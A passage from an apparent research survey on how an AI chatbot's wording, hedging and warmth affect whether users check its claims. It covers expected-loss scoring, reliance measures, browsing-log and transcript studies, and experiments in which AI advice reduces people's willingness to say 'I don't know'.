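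Holding the answer fixed is hard because the "one small trial" answer contains facts that the "clinical research" answer leaves out. That omission is most of what is wrong with the "clinical research" answer, and a tester who allowed only the tone to vary would miss it. It makes more sense to fix the main claim and the system's evidence for it, and to count the choice of what to mention as part of the wording.

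The checking gap is v1 − v0, where v1 is the rate at which listeners check wrong claims and v0 is the rate at which they check right ones. Indiscriminate warnings don't earn a higher score. But the gap doesn't account for the effort of checking or the harm from a mistake, so a claim about a restaurant's opening hours counts as much as one about a drug dose.

Expected loss includes these costs. If e is the share of claims that are wrong, the average loss per claim is

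e(1 − v1·d)L + c[e·v1 + (1 − e)v0]

Expected loss adds the loss from errors that readers miss, because they didn't check or the check failed, to the effort spent on all the checks. Lower is better. The other scores treat wording as good or bad in itself, whereas expected loss measures how well off readers end up. It could also serve as a reward in training, though a model would then learn whatever wording lowers the score.

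Both the checking gap and expected loss need someone to sort claims into right and wrong ones. A tester who wants to measure honesty more directly can use the system's own doubt. If s is the probability that the system gives to a claim being wrong, the loss for that claim is

s(1 − v·d)L + c·v

and the tester averages this over all the claims. This is a fuller version of the comparison between sure and unsure statements, because it uses every level of doubt and takes the stakes into account. If the system's doubts are well calibrated and readers can't spot errors by themselves, it gives the same result on average as the version based on correctness.

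As with the checking gap, the two versions give different results when a system is sincerely overconfident. For example, a system might be wrong 20 percent of the time but estimate only a 2 percent chance of error for each claim. It words everything confidently, and readers check 10 percent of its claims. With L at 10, d at 0.8 and c at 1, the loss is 0.28 by the system's own estimate and 1.94 by its actual error rate. The first figure is close to the best possible because, if only 2 percent of claims were wrong, readers would have no reason to check.

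### An invented example

Expected loss can rank wordings differently from the simpler scores. In this invented example, e stays at 0.2, L at 10 and d at 0.8. Neutral wording leads readers to check 30 percent of claims, confident wording 10 percent and hedged wording 90 percent, whether or not the claims are right. Selective wording expresses doubt mostly where the system is wrong, so readers check 80 percent of the wrong claims and 10 percent of the right ones.

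| Wording | v1 | v0 | Checking gap | Expected loss, c = 1 | Expected loss, c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.82 | 2.12 |
| Always confident | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.94 | 2.04 |
| Always hedged | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.46 | 2.36 |
| Selective | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.96 | 1.20 |

When a check costs 1, hedging everything is better than neutral wording, which is better than constant confidence. When a check costs 2, the order reverses. Checking a randomly chosen claim saves e × d × L, or 1.6, on average, so extra indiscriminate checking reduces the loss if a check costs less than that and increases it if a check costs more. At a cost of exactly 1.6, all three wordings have a loss of 2.00, although their checking rates range from 10 to 90 percent.

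Selective wording is the best of the four at both costs, and at any cost between about 0.24 and 8. Below 0.24, hedging everything is best because the few more errors it catches are worth the extra checking. Above 8, even a claim that is certainly wrong isn't worth checking.

Selective wording cuts the expected loss at c = 1 by almost half, but it also lowers the overall checking rate to 24 percent, 6 points below neutral wording. A tester who looked only at the change in checking rate would conclude that selective wording slightly discourages checking, and would miss the reduction in loss. On the same measure, hedging everything would score a rise of 60 points.

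The checking gap handles this comparison well but can mislead in closer ones. Suppose another wording leads readers to check all the wrong claims and 35 percent of the right ones. Its gap is 0.65, slightly worse than selective wording's 0.7, but its loss at c = 1 is 0.88, better than selective wording's 0.96. Readers check more right claims, but they also check more wrong ones, and each missed error adds a lot to the loss. At c = 2 its loss is 1.36, and selective wording is ahead again. A tester who doesn't know c can report the loss over a range of values, or report v1 and v0 separately so that others can apply their own figures.

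The formula also assumes that a check never leads a reader to reject a correct claim. Suppose this happens in one check out of ten, and that rejecting good advice does as much harm as acting on bad advice. At c = 1, the loss from hedging everything rises from 1.46 to 2.18, which makes it the worst of the four. The loss from constant confidence rises only to 2.02. Selective wording still has by far the lowest loss, at 1.04. Experiments are needed to measure how often checks mislead people, and the results could decide whether general warnings do any good.

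Another simplification is that readers who don't check always act on the claim. In practice, some people will see a hedge and ignore the claim. If the claim was right, they lose the benefit of acting on it, and the formula leaves out this loss. A tester should therefore record whether people accept, reject or check a claim, as KnownLieBench does with its simulated customer.

### How this differs from measuring reliance

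Researchers who study AI-assisted decisions already have several scores for whether people rely on AI when they should. The simplest are the agreement rate (how often a person's final answer matches the AI's) and the switch rate (how often people change their answer after seeing the AI's advice). Raees and Papangelis point out that neither rate measures whether the advice people followed was right. Someone who always agrees with an accurate system will have a high agreement rate and good results even if they can't tell good advice from bad.

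Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by asking people for an answer before they see the advice. Their measure has two parts. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the advice when their first answer is wrong and the advice is right. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their first answer when it is right and the advice is wrong. Ideally both would be 100 percent.

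In a test of the measure, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the AI's verdict, and the other half also saw which words had influenced it. Highlighting these words raised relative AI reliance from 29.6 to 38.9 percent, a result at the edge of statistical significance, while relative self-reliance hardly changed (71.9 and 69.5 percent). On average, highlighting seems to have helped people accept good advice without making them accept more bad advice.

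A single combined score can hide this kind of detail. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations improved the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But they didn't measurably help people tell right advice from wrong. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them. If most of the advice is right, an overall score can rise just because people follow more of it. The overall checking rate has a similar problem, so reports should give v1 and v0 separately.

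The measure that Schemmer and colleagues use excludes cases where the person's first answer already matches the AI's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also notes that nobody can infer reliance from those cases, because the person might have given the same final answer without any advice. Excluding them makes sense for studying reliance, but some of the most useful checks happen in these cases. If a reader and a chatbot both believe that a supplement works, and the reader opens the trial and finds that the evidence is poor, the check has corrected a shared mistake. Schemmer and colleagues treat this outcome as collaboration and set it aside. An older, simpler approach, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, counts it as appropriate reliance, and a third counts it as "beneficial under-reliance".

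People also often have no first answer when they ask a chatbot a question. Asking them for one would make the experiment less realistic and might make them think harder about the advice than usual. A checking score doesn't need a first answer, since the tester only has to see whether the person looked anything up.

Reliance measures also miss a skipped check when the answer happens to be right. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, argue that outcome-based measures can't distinguish people who rely on a system for good reasons from people who comply blindly. They recorded participants' on-screen actions during the work.

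Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate how often people follow an AI from whether they follow it on the right occasions, a distinction that is also useful for checking. They define reliance as the probability that someone follows the AI when its recommendation differs from their own. They then compare people with an ideally rational decision-maker who has the same information, and divide the shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong occasions. To separate the two, they calculate how well the rational decision-maker would do if forced to follow the AI exactly as often as people did.

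Guo and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment with law-school admission questions and found that participants had followed the AI more than they should have, as the original researchers suspected. But this excess reduced their performance very little. Most of the shortfall came from following the AI on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, telling people how accurate the AI was led to about the same reliance loss as showing them a heat map of influential words, but less discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues suggest designing explanations that help people recognise where the AI is likely to fail, instead of trying to adjust their overall trust.

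The losses from the invented wordings can be split in a similar way. At c = 1, the lowest possible loss is 0.60, which would require readers to check every wrong claim and no right ones. Hedging everything gives a loss 0.86 higher, with 0.70 from the amount of checking and 0.16 from checking right claims while missing some wrong ones. Selective wording gives a loss 0.36 higher, with only 0.04 from the amount of checking and 0.32 from readers checking right claims instead of wrong ones. A lab trying to improve selective wording should therefore change where it expresses doubt and keep the overall level the same. No real reader could reach 0.60, because that would take perfect knowledge of which claims are wrong. Guo and colleagues' benchmark is fairer because it requires only the best use of the information people have.

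### Complacency and the right amount of checking

Researchers who study pilots and plant operators have long argued about how to tell when people monitor a machine too little. When an operator misses a fault in an automated system, investigators may call the operator complacent. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that this is to "blame the operator for failure to detect signals", in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*. A pilot with several instruments to watch can't look at all of them at once, so will occasionally miss something even with the best possible routine. An investigator therefore has to know how often the pilot should have looked before calling the pilot complacent.

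*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* works this out for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks is automated. It assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention, finds the one with the lowest penalty, and compares participants with it. People who used constantly reliable automation monitored it in a way that had a higher penalty than the best routine. That routine was the same however reliable the automation was, whereas reliability matters a great deal in the checking model, because people have less reason to check a system that is rarely wrong.

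The checking model supports the objection to blaming people for every missed error. In the invented example, a reader who knows only that the chatbot is wrong 20 percent of the time saves 1.6 on average by making a check. If a check costs 2, the reader is right not to make any, even though this means acting on every error. A score based only on the number of missed errors would count this sensible decision as a fault in either the reader or the wording.

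But the chatbot may have information that the reader lacks. Suppose it accurately assigns a 50 percent chance of error to a quarter of its claims and a 10 percent chance to the rest, for an average of 20 percent. If it words all the claims alike, the reader's best policy is still to check nothing, and the expected loss is 2.00 per claim. If it marks the doubtful claims, the reader can check only those, and the expected loss falls to 1.50. The reader makes the best decision the available information allows in both cases, so the extra loss of 0.50 comes entirely from the chatbot's failure to mark the doubtful claims.

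## How checking is recorded, and how often people do it

Every score in the previous section depends on v, the share of readers who check a claim. Published figures for v range from 1 percent to more than half. Much of that spread comes from how researchers recorded checks and whether they divided by the number of people, searches, replies or conversations.

| Method | What it records | What it misses |
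|---|---|---|
| Survey | What people remember doing or expect to do, including checks away from a screen | How often they really do it |
| Clicks on a study page | Which link a participant opened, and when | Searches in another tab or on another device |
| Browser tracking | The sites a participant visits in that browser | Other devices, and what the participant read on each page |
| Chat transcripts | Requests for evidence and objections sent to the chatbot | Everything outside the chat |
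| Watching people work | Most of their steps, with their reasons | Later checks, and how people behave when nobody is watching |

### What people say they do

Surveys cover the widest range of checks, because people can report a phone call to a pharmacist as easily as a web search. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, cite a worldwide study by the accounting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne, which found that 66 percent of employees relied on the output of language models without verifying it. They also cite an index from the consultancy EY, which found that fewer than a third of users regularly verified what AI produced. Both figures are shares of people, so neither shows what share of answers is checked. An employee who looks up every legal citation but never a recipe could truthfully report either verifying AI output or relying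 on it unverified.

Ryser and colleagues surveyed 187 users, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, and 11 percent said they deliberately adjust their trust to the situation. One wrote that they trust ChatGPT completely when an error would be harmless, but only 70 to 80 percent when the answer has to be right. This fits the checking model, in which a larger loss L makes checking more worthwhile.

*Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes a nationally representative British survey that Ipsos carried out for the publishers' body AOP. Of ChatGPT users, 26 percent said they would click at least one media link in an answer. The figure was 34 percent for a Google search with an AI Overview (the machine-written summary at the top of the results) and 37 percent for AI Mode (Google's chatbot-like search). The AOP has an interest in these results because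 publishers lose visitors when people don't click.

About a third of people saw no need to click when they completely trusted the source, and about a third saw no need when they completely distrusted it. Those who distrusted the source presumably disregarded the answer, but a tester who recorded only clicks couldn't tell them from people who believed it.

Reeves also argues that habit makes people stop clicking. Almost 40 percent of daily AI Mode users finish their search inside it, compared with about a quarter of people who use it once a month. But people who are satisfied with its answers would also use it more often, and one survey can't separate the two explanations.

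### What people click

Browsing logs give much lower figures. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults who had installed a tracking app. In March 2025 they made 68,879 different Google searches, 12,593 of which produced an AI summary. They clicked a link inside the summary on 1 percent of their visits to such pages, although 88 percent of the summaries cited three or more sources.

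The Ipsos survey's figure of 34 percent is higher partly because Ipsos asked whether people would click at least one link, whereas Pew counted every visit. About 520 of Pew's 900 participants saw a summary that month, and they saw roughly 24 each. If every summary had a 1 percent chance of a click, about a fifth of those 520 people would still click at least once in the month. The rest of the difference could come from the year, the country or people overestimating how often they click.

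Pew found that people clicked an ordinary search result on 8 percent of visits when the page had a summary and 15 percent when it didn't. Pew did not assign the summaries at random, and Google shows them more often for long searches and for questions, which people may treat differently anyway. Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen avoided this problem by randomly assigning about 1,000 people to Google with or without the summaries. According to MediaCat's *Study*, the summaries cut clicks by 40 percent without making people more satisfied.

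Fewer clicks on search results don't necessarily mean less checking, because people who see a summary already have an answer, so their clicks are more likely to be checks than those of people who click to find one. Pew's 1 percent is therefore the closer match to a checking rate. It is also the least certain of these figures, because the researchers inferred clicks from the next address in the log, reconstructed each page by running the search again in April, and counted only the first three links in each summary.

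### Tracking browsers during an experiment

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, recorded which websites 199 participants visited while each answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's help. The page showed an answer from the chatbot, which was built on GPT-4.1, with links to its sources. Participants could question the chatbot further, press a button for a Google search, or go anywhere else on the web.

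The chatbot answered three questions correctly and three incorrectly for each participant, and the researchers randomised which ones. One question was which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, in 2001, and the wrong answer was Asian elephants, whose success in 2006 became more famous. The researchers also randomly assigned each participant a neutral chatbot or a warm one, which gave the same answers but added emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and a friendly sign-off.

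A Chrome extension logged the address of each page participants viewed, but not what they did there. Participants could see the log and delete entries. In an earlier experiment on hedged answers, people were asked after every question whether they had used another source. The researchers chose logging instead because repeated asking is tiring and depends on people's willingness to say.

Most people either always checked or never did. Counting only ordinary websites, not other chatbots or AI search summaries, 82 people looked something up for all six questions, 63 for none, and 54 for only some. On any one question, about 55 percent of participants visited at least one ordinary website.

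Participants were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong, so the checking gap was close to zero. This isn't surprising, because the researchers gave the right and wrong answers to each question a similar structure and working links, and participants knew little about the topics. Much like readers of the invented chatbot that words all its claims alike, they had almost no way to tell which answers needed checking. The study also can't rule out a modest effect. For someone who would check half the wrong answers, the results are compatible with checking anywhere from about 38 to 62 percent of the right ones.

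People who trusted chatbots were much less likely to visit ordinary websites or other AI sources, but were more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions. Trust was the strongest predictor of checking on ordinary websites, but participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the task. By then, those who had checked might have found three errors in the chatbot's answers, and one participant explained their distrust by saying that its answers were mostly wrong. The link may therefore arise partly because checking lowered trust. People also visited ordinary websites more often when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but they also rated difficulty after answering.

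Warmth had no clear effect on whether people checked, but the odds that a participant would choose the chatbot's wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot as with the neutral one. The estimate for right answers was almost as large but narrowly missed statistical significance, so warmth may make people agree more whether or not the chatbot is right. The evidence is therefore thin for Yazan and colleagues' view that warmth is a particular danger when the chatbot errs. Either way, people can visit as many websites as before and still side more often with a friendly chatbot, and this would not show up in a checking score.

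### Which sources went with accuracy

Participants who visited a larger number of ordinary websites did not give more accurate answers, whether the chatbot was right or wrong. But accuracy rose with the number of other AI sources people consulted and the number of messages they sent to the chatbot. Yazan and colleagues therefore suggest that checking with a second AI tool could be a good strategy.

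Their further analysis makes this doubtful. People who used more AI sources overall were more accurate, but they were no more accurate on the questions where they used more AI sources than usual. This suggests that their accuracy came from something about them, such as skill at searching, rather than from the AI sources. The association was also clearest when the chatbot's original answer was right, and a second AI source mostly had to confirm it.

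The questions also put web searches at a disadvantage, because Yazan and colleagues wrote most of them to exploit conflicts between sources. One asked which South American country has the most plant diversity after Brazil. The right answer was Colombia, but the chatbot answered Venezuela, and a Wikipedia page also ranked Venezuela above Colombia. Ordinary websites may well be more helpful when the sources agree.

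Participants who knew more about how chatbots work did better when the chatbot was wrong, although they didn't check more often. Perhaps they judged what they found more carefully. A checking rate counts a careful comparison of three sources the same as a glance at one misleading page.

### How far to trust the tracking

The logs differ from what participants wrote about themselves. Asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 33 described checking every answer, 51 didn't mention checking, and 115 said it depended on the answer. In the logs, 82 people visited ordinary websites for every question, and only 54 did so for just some questions. The groups in the logs are very different in size from the self-reported ones, though Yazan and colleagues consider the two results consistent because each has three groups. Some mismatch is expected, since the question wasn't about how often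 people checked. Still, many people who describe themselves as selective may be following a habit.

The experiment tracked participants' whole browser, and only about 1 percent of the ordinary pages they visited were ones the chatbot had linked to. Counting only clicks on the chatbot's links would have missed nearly all of the checking.

The rate of 55 percent is probably much higher than the rate in daily life. Participants had a search button below every answer, a small bonus for accuracy and questions designed to be difficult. Most people who started the survey quit when they learned that they had to install the extension, so those who stayed may be unusual. Some could also have used a separate browser window to avoid the tracking, which would make the logged rate too low.

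### Readers who always or never check

When habits differ this much, a score needs either a great many readers or a design that compares each reader with themselves. The counts from Yazan and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much people differ. The 145 people who always or never visited an ordinary website did not vary from question to question, so even if the other 54 varied as much as possible, at least two-thirds of the variation in checking was between people.

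A test that shows each reader one answer needs about 3,100 readers to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point difference in checking rate between two wordings, at the usual 5 percent significance level. If each reader sees six answers, all in the same wording, the test still needs about 2,250 readers, because the extra answers mostly show how often that person tends to check. If each reader sees three answers in each wording, about 170 readers are enough. These figures assume that the wording affects everyone equally, so a real test would need more readers, but showing each person both wordings would still require far fewer than showing them only one.

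Yazan and colleagues gave each participant both correct and incorrect answers, but varied the chatbot's warmth between participants. The margin of error for the effect on visits to ordinary websites was three and a half times as wide for warmth as for correctness. Measuring the effect of warmth as precisely would have taken about twelve times as many participants. The lack of a clear effect from warmth is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot's tone makes no difference to checking.

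If readers see both wordings, a hedged answer may make them suspicious of the plain answer that follows. A tester can vary the order to see whether it matters. Fatigue could also be a problem in longer tests. Over six questions, participants visited ordinary websites at a steady rate but sent the chatbot fewer messages as they went on.

Scoring a single answer, rather than a style of wording, always takes many readers. When about 55 percent of readers check, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way with 100 readers and about 5 with 400. A benchmark with hundreds of answers would be expensive to run on people at that precision, which is one reason to use simulated listeners.

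Testers could also choose tasks that give habitual checkers a reason to be selective. The six questions in this experiment were all obscure and carried the same bonus, so someone who thought one check worthwhile had little reason to skip the next. Mixing trivial and serious claims, or attaching a real penalty to each search, would probably move more people away from always or never checking. A change in wording is more likely to affect people who are undecided about whether to check.

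### Questions put to the chatbot

Chat transcripts offer much larger samples and people's own questions. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 489,283 pairs of messages from 98,007 conversations. Each pair was a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. Some users had publicly shared their conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok or Perplexity, while others had agreed to let researchers collect their ChatGPT conversations.

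A language model labelled a user's message as checking if the user asked for evidence, for the grounds of a claim or for confirmation, as in "Are you sure?" It labelled a message as challenging if the user disputed the answer or offered a correction, and as accepting if the user simply carried on. About a quarter of the pairs of answers and replies didn't qualify, because the answer made no checkable claim or the user didn't engage with it. Of the remaining 368,644 replies, 28.7 percent were checking or challenging.

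That figure doesn't measure how often people check, because a user who objects that a trial had no placebo group may have just read the trial or may remember it from last year. Requests for evidence are less common. Of the replies users sent immediately after accepting an answer, 8.2 percent were checks and 10.1 percent were challenges.

Biswas and Lin found that 31.9 percent of the answers invoked research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33 percent contained a web address. The "clinical research" answer about the herbal supplement is one of the many that mention evidence without giving the reader a link.

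The true gap is probably smaller. The researchers detected appeals to authority by matching phrases, and a hand check of about 20 matches found that two-thirds were correct. Applying that rate would lower the 31.9 percent figure to about 21 percent. The exported ChatGPT and Gemini conversations also had no separate field for sources, so they may lack links that users saw on screen. Even in Perplexity's records, which do have such fields, about 40 percent of the answers that seemed to cite something had no source attached.

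### Do features of the answer predict checking?

Expressions of uncertainty were weakly associated with checking. After an answer that expressed uncertainty, the ratio of checking to accepting was 10 percent higher than after other answers, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 4 percent higher. In conversations about writing, the association with checking was stronger, at 18 percent, but this amounted to only 1.1 percentage points. In technical help, users responded to uncertain answers with slightly more checks and fewer challenges.

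When the chatbot suggested that the user verify something, the ratio of checking to accepting was 23 percent higher, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 24 percent higher. After a refusal, the ratio for checking was 83 percent higher, and the ratio for challenging was about twice as high. Confident language had no clear association with checking.

These comparisons can't show whether the wording affected checking. Chatbots may hedge on questions that are hard or contested, and users may have checked those answers anyway. Phrase matching also makes errors. In a hand check, 72 percent of the expressions of uncertainty it found were real, and false matches usually make an association look weaker than it is. The experiments on hedging avoid both problems by changing the wording while keeping the answer the same.

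Biswas and Lin also tested how well these features of an answer predict whether a user will accept, check or challenge it. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the features scored 0.551. The topic, type of request and position in the conversation scored slightly higher, at 0.592. Surface features this crude would be of little use for scoring answers without readers. The researchers recorded only whether each of eleven features was present, so a more detailed analysis of the text might do better.

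In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five qualifying replies, users questioned or disputed at least 71 percent of the answers. These conversations were more common in technical help and information seeking than in writing. About a fifth of the variation in questioning was between conversations, compared with at least two-thirds between people in the browser-tracking experiment. The difference may be partly because real conversations mix trivial and important claims, and partly because people who habitually check do much of it outside the chat.

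Questioning one answer doesn't seem to make users much more likely to question the next. Across all conversations, users were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question an answer if they had questioned the previous one, but this is mostly because users question answers more in some conversations than in others. When Biswas and Lin compared turns within the same conversation, their estimates ranged from a drop of 2.9 points to a rise of 7.6, depending on the method and the length of the conversations. If the smaller estimates are right, a tester can treat checks prompted by one answer as roughly independent of checks on the next.

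The labels are less reliable than a reader might assume from the sample size. One person reviewed a sample and agreed with 89 percent of the checking labels, 92 percent of the challenging labels and 81 percent of the accepting labels. Nobody measured how many checks the model had missed, or whether a second person would have made the same judgments.

The transcripts also leave out users who never replied. In the supplement example, one reader orders a bottle and the other opens the trial. Neither has any reason to write back to the chatbot, so both would be missing from these data, even though a checking score has to distinguish between them.

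### Anthropic's figures for Claude

Companies that run chatbots have access to far more conversations than they publish. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) used Claude to classify 9,830 conversations of several exchanges each, all from one week in January 2026. Users checked facts in 8.7 percent of them, questioned Claude's reasoning in 15.8 percent, and pointed out that it might be missing context in 20.3 percent.

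Anthropic's rate of 8.7 percent per conversation is far below the 28.7 percent per reply that Biswas and Lin found, although a conversation gives a user several chances to check and so ought to have the higher rate. The two studies covered different users and models, and they also defined checking differently. Anthropic counted checks of facts and claims that matter, while Biswas and Lin counted any request for confirmation and any disagreement. Anyone who quotes either figure as the rate at which people check AI should say which behaviour it covers.

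Users checked facts less often when Claude produced something like a document, an app or a piece of code (5.5 percent of those conversations, compared with 9.2 percent of the others), even though they gave it more detailed instructions. A polished product may look as if it needs no checking. Anthropic also suggests that factual precision may matter less for some of these tasks, or that people may test the product elsewhere, for instance by running the code, which the transcripts wouldn't show.

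### Checks that leave no trace

Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 academic researchers use chatbots for tasks from their own work. Participants shared their screens and said what they were thinking. They learned only afterwards that the study was about verification.

All the participants compared the chatbot's answers with what they already knew. This is often the easiest check, and it leaves no trace in a log or transcript. People who check this way may also notice an error and deliberately let it go. One participant noticed that the chatbot had named the wrong version of a model, but moved on because it made no difference to the task. Six people reported accepting inaccuracies in this way, and a tester would record them as having missed the errors.

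Six participants also postponed checking until they needed the information for a paper, a dataset or other work. That is sensible, since many claims are never used. But an experiment that stops recording when the participant submits an answer would count every postponed check as skipped. Testers could ask participants a week later what they had done with the information, although the answers would again depend on memory.

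One check with a good result could reduce later checking. A participant who doubted a quotation searched for it in the original paper and found its two halves in separate sentences. The participant then accepted the next two quotations without looking. This is only an illustration, since there were 16 people, but it suggests that testers should record what a check found as well as whether it took place.

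A test that compares two wordings can still work if it misses some checks, as long as it misses about the same share under both. If a tester sees only half of all checks, a real difference of ten points will look like five, but the tester can still tell which wording is better. The comparison fails when the wording changes where people check. Suppose 20 percent of readers look up a claim whether or not the answer contains a link. They all use a search engine when there is no link, but half of them click the link when there is one. A study page that records only clicks would show checking rise from 0 to 10 percent, although the same 20 percent of readers checked in both cases.

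## How the presence of an answer and its expressed confidence change checking

The scores described earlier compare different wordings of an answer, but having an answer at all may change people's behaviour more than its wording does. Recent experiments on whether people still admit they don't know something show how large the effect of having an answer can be.

### Saying "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as what Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. They could always leave a question blank or say they didn't know, which the researchers call judgement suspension. Some participants could also see an answer from an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. Its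 answers were nearly always wrong, because text on the internet rarely mentions such details. For example, it said Monica drives a 2007 Fiat 500, when her car is a blue Toyota Aygo.

The researchers wanted the advice to be bad because, if it had been good, taking it would have been sensible and fewer admissions of ignorance would not have been concerning.

In Study 1a, people suspended judgement on 36 percent of questions without the AI and on 6 percent when they could ask it. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so in Study 1b the researchers showed stored wrong answers instead, and the rate of suspended judgement fell from 44 to 3 percent. The rate also fell in Study 4, from 35 to 1 percent, when the advice appeared automatically beside each question.

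Most of the extra answers were wrong. Across the groups who weren't paid for accuracy, people answered 27.5 percent of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2 percent with it. Since the AI groups answered more questions but got fewer right, some people must have dropped an answer they knew or could have worked out.

In Study 2, people's average confidence in each answer, rated from 0 to 100, also rose from 29.6 without AI to 75.9 with it. If these ratings are treated as probabilities, the perceived chance of error fell from about 70 percent to 24 percent, while the actual chance rose to about 90 percent. In the checking model, the drop in perceived error makes the same check worth only about a third as much to them.

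### What payment changed

In Studies 2 to 4, half the participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for suspending judgement. Under this rule, answering earns money on average only when the answer is more likely right than wrong. The table shows the share of questions on which people suspended judgement.

| | No AI, unpaid | No AI, paid | AI, unpaid | AI, paid |
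|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| Study 3 | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Study 4 (automatic advice) | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |

Payment had no clear effect on suspension in Study 2, where people read the rule only once, at the start. Asking for confidence ratings may also have encouraged them to guess. In Study 3 the researchers dropped the ratings and repeated the rule before every question, and payment then raised suspension both with and without AI. In Study 4 the increase was statistically significant only with AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on suspension, but they found no significant evidence of this in any of the three studies.

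In Study 3, payment also made people ask for advice less often, on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. Their share of correct answers rose from 11 to 16 percent when AI was available and stayed about the same when it wasn't. So people could resist the advice somewhat when they had a reason to, but they still did far worse than people who never saw it. Under the payment rule, the average paid participant in Study 3 would have lost about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it.

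These sums were small, and larger ones might have a larger effect. The AI was also wrong far more often than the chatbots people normally use. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash frequently got the other film questions right, although all three missed the one about Monica's car. When advice is usually right, it is mostly good for people to stop saying "I don't know", but nobody has tested whether they stop to the same degree in that case.

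### Suspending judgement and checking

Suspending judgement is related to checking, because someone who notices that they don't know has a reason to look. But a person can check without suspending judgement, by looking up the answer and giving it, or suspend judgement without checking, by writing "I don't know" and moving on. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether anyone consulted another source, so their results can't show how often people checked.

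An earlier experiment in *I'm Not Sure, But...* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) comes closer. It gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Three groups also saw answers with links from a fictional AI search engine. The answers actually came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and half were wrong. After each question, participants said what they had based their final answer on.

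People based their final answer on their own internet search for an estimated 92.9 percent of questions when they had no AI answers, and 19.1 percent when they had plain AI answers. This gap overstates the loss of checking because, as with clicks on Google results, people without an answer have to search just to get one. The same problem makes it hard to interpret a finding by Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) that people made fewer queries when a language model answered their searches than when they used a traditional search engine.

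In both experiments, people relied too much on wrong answers. Participants in the study by Kim and colleagues got 64.7 percent of the relevant questions right on their own and 33.0 percent right after reading a wrong AI answer. When the AI was right, its answer raised accuracy from 77.9 to 88.5 percent. Spatharioti and colleagues found that accuracy was comparable to that of traditional search when the model was right.

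### "I'm not sure, but..."

Kim and colleagues ran their experiment mainly to see whether hedges reduce this overreliance. One group saw plain answers that began with "Yes" or "No". A second group saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", on half the answers. A third saw impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like", on half. The answers were identical after the opening words, so any difference came from the hedge.

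The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge was no more likely on a wrong answer than on a right one, and readers who took it as a sign of error were misled. This is a good way to measure how hedging affects readers, but it can't show the effect of hedges placed where errors are more likely.

People who saw plain answers from the AI agreed with them 80.9 percent of the time and were right 63.9 percent of the time. With first-person hedges, agreement fell to 74.8 percent and accuracy rose to 72.8 percent. The changes with impersonal hedges were smaller (77.6 percent agreement and 67.9 percent accuracy) and could have been due to chance. People who had no AI were right 74.2 percent of the time, slightly more often than even the first-person group.

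The evidence on checking is weaker. Use of other sources did not differ clearly between the three AI groups. Within the first-person group, people were more likely to say they had relied on their own search after a hedged answer (34.1 percent) than after a plain one (23.0 percent). With impersonal hedges, the share rose from 19.2 to 26.9 percent, but this was not significant. Recorded clicks on the AI's links in the first-person group instead fell, from 14.3 percent on plain answers to 9.9 percent on hedged ones, though this too could be chance.

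The evidence that a hedge prompts checking comes mainly from what people said about their own searches. Eleven participants wrote that the system's uncertainty had led them to use its links, and 13 wrote that it had led them to search for themselves.

The link data also show that these figures are hard to interpret. For plain answers, the statistical model estimated a link-click rate of 2.7 percent, but the raw averages for the three AI groups were all between 30 and 35 percent. The model's estimate is for a typical participant, whose rate can be far below the average if many people hardly ever click and others click nearly every time. The estimates for internet searches come from the same kind of model, so the true averages with and without AI are probably closer together than 19.1 and 92.9 percent. Participants also reported reading the linked sources far more often than they clicked the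 links. One explained that a link title matching the AI's answer was confirmation enough.

### Hedges that affect the answers around them

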